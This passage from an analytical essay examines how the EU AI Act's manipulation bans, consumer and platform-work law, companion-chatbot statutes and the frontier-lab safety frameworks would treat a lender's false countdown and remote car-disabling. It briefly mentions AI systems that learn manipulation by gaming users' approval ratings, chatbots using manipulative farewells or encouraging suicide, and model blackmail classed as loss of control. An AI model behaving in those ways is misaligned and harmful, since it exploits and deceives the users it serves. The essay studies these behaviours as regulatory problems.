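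In the European Commission's first proposal for the EU AI Act, the ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Critics thought this too narrow, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Act defines none of the three terms. The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy.

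The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, despite the word "purposefully". Citing Carroll, Chan and colleagues, the Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming the ratings people give it. The ban can therefore apply to the system's own behaviour, which means the law treats machines without intentions as capable of manipulation. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the developer took appropriate precautions. A company that rewarded a chatbot for users' approval, and never checked for the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, would probably struggle to use this exemption.

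The recitals also extend the ban to techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. Susser and colleagues would call that coercion. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that acted as Janice's father did, because she could have resisted the guilt and gone to New York.

The guidelines define deception more broadly than ordinary speech does, since a system can deceive people without anyone intending it to. A language model's accidental errors may fall outside the ban if the developer has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't meant for or used in sensitive fields such as health.

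*Distorted behaviour.* The regulator need only show that the technique is likely to change what people do, not that a particular borrower signed because of the clock. The Commission borrows this idea from consumer law, where the test is how an average consumer would respond. When a system tailors its manipulation to each person, regulators may consider the effect on specific individuals instead, because the average borrower may never see the message that frightened a particular one.

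The Commission's guidelines say that material distortion involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception" beyond lawful persuasion. But a test based on informed decisions works poorly for coercion. The driver with the dead car understands her options exactly, and the lender could truthfully say it had told her everything.

The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally wouldn't qualify, but serious injury would, as would a chatbot that encourages suicide. Many small effects may add up to significant harm, which matters for companion apps because dependence on them can build over months.

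The Act does not list interference with someone's autonomy as a harm, so in effect its ban requires both a process harm and an outcome harm. The driver who takes the loan she would have chosen anyway suffers what Susser and colleagues consider the central wrong, but the Act does not protect her unless the same system is likely to do significant harm to other people.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

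Paragraph (b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique.

The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes. An economic situation can be temporary, so recent unemployment or over-indebtedness may count under paragraph (b). Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits it may still breach paragraph (a). Paragraph (b) also doesn't cover ordinary commercial targeting, such as targeting people by the model of their phone.

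Unlike paragraph (a), paragraph (b) does not require that the system impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision, and this difference matters a good deal for coercion. The Commission explains that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce that ability and leave people unable to protect themselves as others might. This explanation fits a child better than it fits the driver, who is behind on her loan but thinks clearly. Even so, paragraph (b) is the better route for her. If an AI system picked out over-indebted borrowers whose cars were worth disabling, and so got them to accept ruinous terms, a regulator could argue that the system exploited their situation and would not have to show that it confused them.

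The guidelines are less helpful about bias. Under them, a system that unintentionally treats poor people worse because of its training data does not automatically exploit them. But a company should count as exploiting their vulnerability if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing about it.

### Is the threshold too high?

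The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and that some of the conditions are highly subjective. For example, it doubts that anyone could easily establish when a technique has affected how a person forms values and opinions. The Act does not define the terms "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive", "vulnerability" and "significant harm", which it uses. The European Commission has supplied meanings, but it states in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that they are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

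Article 5 of the EU AI Act might not ban a practice that causes small losses to many people. If a lender's false countdown costs each of a million borrowers $40, the lender takes $40 million. The Commission tells regulators to consider how many people a practice affects, but it also says the effect on individuals must be significant in every case. On that reading, the ban might not apply to this lender, though it could apply if a single borrower lost $40,000.

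There is still a good argument for a high threshold. These are outright bans, and they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is partly why the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly. A low threshold would leave ordinary advertisers and the makers of exercise apps unsure whether an emotional appeal was illegal.

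Other laws also cover much of the conduct that falls below the significant-harm threshold. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. It lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force an immediate decision. This describes the countdown almost exactly, whether or not AI is involved. The directive also forbids aggressive practices, including coercion and undue influence, and one sign of them is a threat to do something that the trader has no legal right to do. This test uses a baseline much like Wertheimer's.

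The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the EU's data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and that the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing deceptive or manipulative interfaces. How these rules interact with the AI Act is still unclear. Data protection law can also apply where the AI Act doesn't, because the data protection rules on automated decisions refer to significant effects rather than significant harm. Profiling voters, for example, might affect them significantly without causing them significant harm.

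So the 2005 directive can still protect a consumer whose case doesn't meet the AI Act's threshold. Other people have less protection, because the directive covers only what traders do to consumers. It doesn't cover a benefit claimant facing a debt notice or a voter talking to a campaign's chatbot. The Act does cover public authorities, but each member state decides whether and how far its own can be fined. If legislators wanted to lower the threshold anywhere, the strongest case would be for decisions by public bodies, because the people affected can't choose to deal with a different one.

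The EU widened the list of bans in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, and the 2025 guidelines don't cover them, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

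These additions affect sexual extortion with faked images only by restricting the supply of those images. Criminal law still governs the threat itself, as it would if the photograph were real.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

Article 5 covers particular systems and their effects on people. Developers of the largest models also assess what a model could do before they know who will use it. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps them show that they meet the Act's duties. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

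Google DeepMind added a similar threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into the mechanisms of manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues had begun.

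OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because OpenAI decided it did not meet the new criteria for tracked risks. Under these criteria, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

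The later experiments support part of this reasoning. The AI's effect on opinions in the 2026 contest had largely faded months later, so it does not look irremediable. The claim that persuasion can't be measured is harder to defend after studies with tens of thousands of participants. The alternative measures also have a weakness, because a company can investigate an influence operation only once the model is in use, while a test before release could warn it in advance. OpenAI signed the EU's code, so it has committed to assessing harmful manipulation for models it offers in Europe, regardless of what its own framework tracks.

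All these thresholds concern very large-scale harm, so a chatbot that cheats borrowers one at a time would fall far below them. DeepMind's threshold also depends on what a model is able to do, so training a model not to use manipulative tactics would not necessarily bring it below the threshold. None of the three documents treats coercion as a separate risk. Under the EU's code, help with extorting ransoms would fit more naturally under cyberattacks, and blackmail by a model would fit more naturally under loss of control.

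### Workers and companion chatbots

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses coercion more directly than any of these frameworks. It requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account, and it forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

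"Undue pressure" has an advantage over the AI Act's wording because nobody has to show that a worker misunderstood anything. An Uber driver who accepted trips to avoid being logged out could complain of pressure even if she knew about the penalty. The directive doesn't say how much pressure is undue, so courts will face the same questions about baselines and alternatives that philosophers have faced.

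New York and California have addressed manipulation through laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It also requires companies to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and to take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for these users.

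These rules address deception about what the chatbot is and some of the worst outcomes. They do little about the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, which can work even on someone who knows she is talking to a machine. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft banned emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, and the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also required companion services to let users leave easily and without obstruction. This requirement applies to the farewell messages much more directly than the American laws do,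 because it covers what a chatbot does when someone tries to leave. However, terms such as "unreasonable decisions" would give officials wide discretion, and the same draft barred content that endangered national security or spread rumours, so officials could also use rules against manipulation to control what users hear.

### The countdown and the disabled car

The table applies the main definitions to the lender's two acts, supposing that it operates wherever the rule applies.

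| Definition or rule | False countdown | Disabled car |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Economic loss, or emotional manipulation | Economic loss or loss of control |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulation, through deception | Coercion, except that the chatbot's message also fits "threats" |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | No obvious place |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Banned if significant harm is likely | Doubtful, since she can make an informed decision |
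| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Banned if it exploits her poverty and significant harm is likely | Possibly banned, if an AI system exploits her debt and significant harm is likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Always unfair | Depends on the lender's legal rights and how it uses them |
| EU code of practice and DeepMind's threshold | Too small, unless repeated on a vast scale | Not covered |
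| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| Platform Work Directive | Not covered, since she is a borrower | Not covered, for the same reason |
| California's companion law | Not covered, since customer-service bots are exempt | Not covered |

All three taxonomies cover the countdown, and the clearest rule against it is more than twenty years old. The disabled car is harder to fit under nearly all of these frameworks and laws. If a fixed rule disables the car on the fifth day after a missed payment, the AI Act probably doesn't apply, even if an AI chatbot delivers the message. If the lender instead used a model to predict which borrowers would give in, the decision would fall under the Act, although a driver stranded twenty miles from her night shift would be in the same position. Her best argument would be that the lender had no right to disable the car, which depends on her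 contract and credit law.
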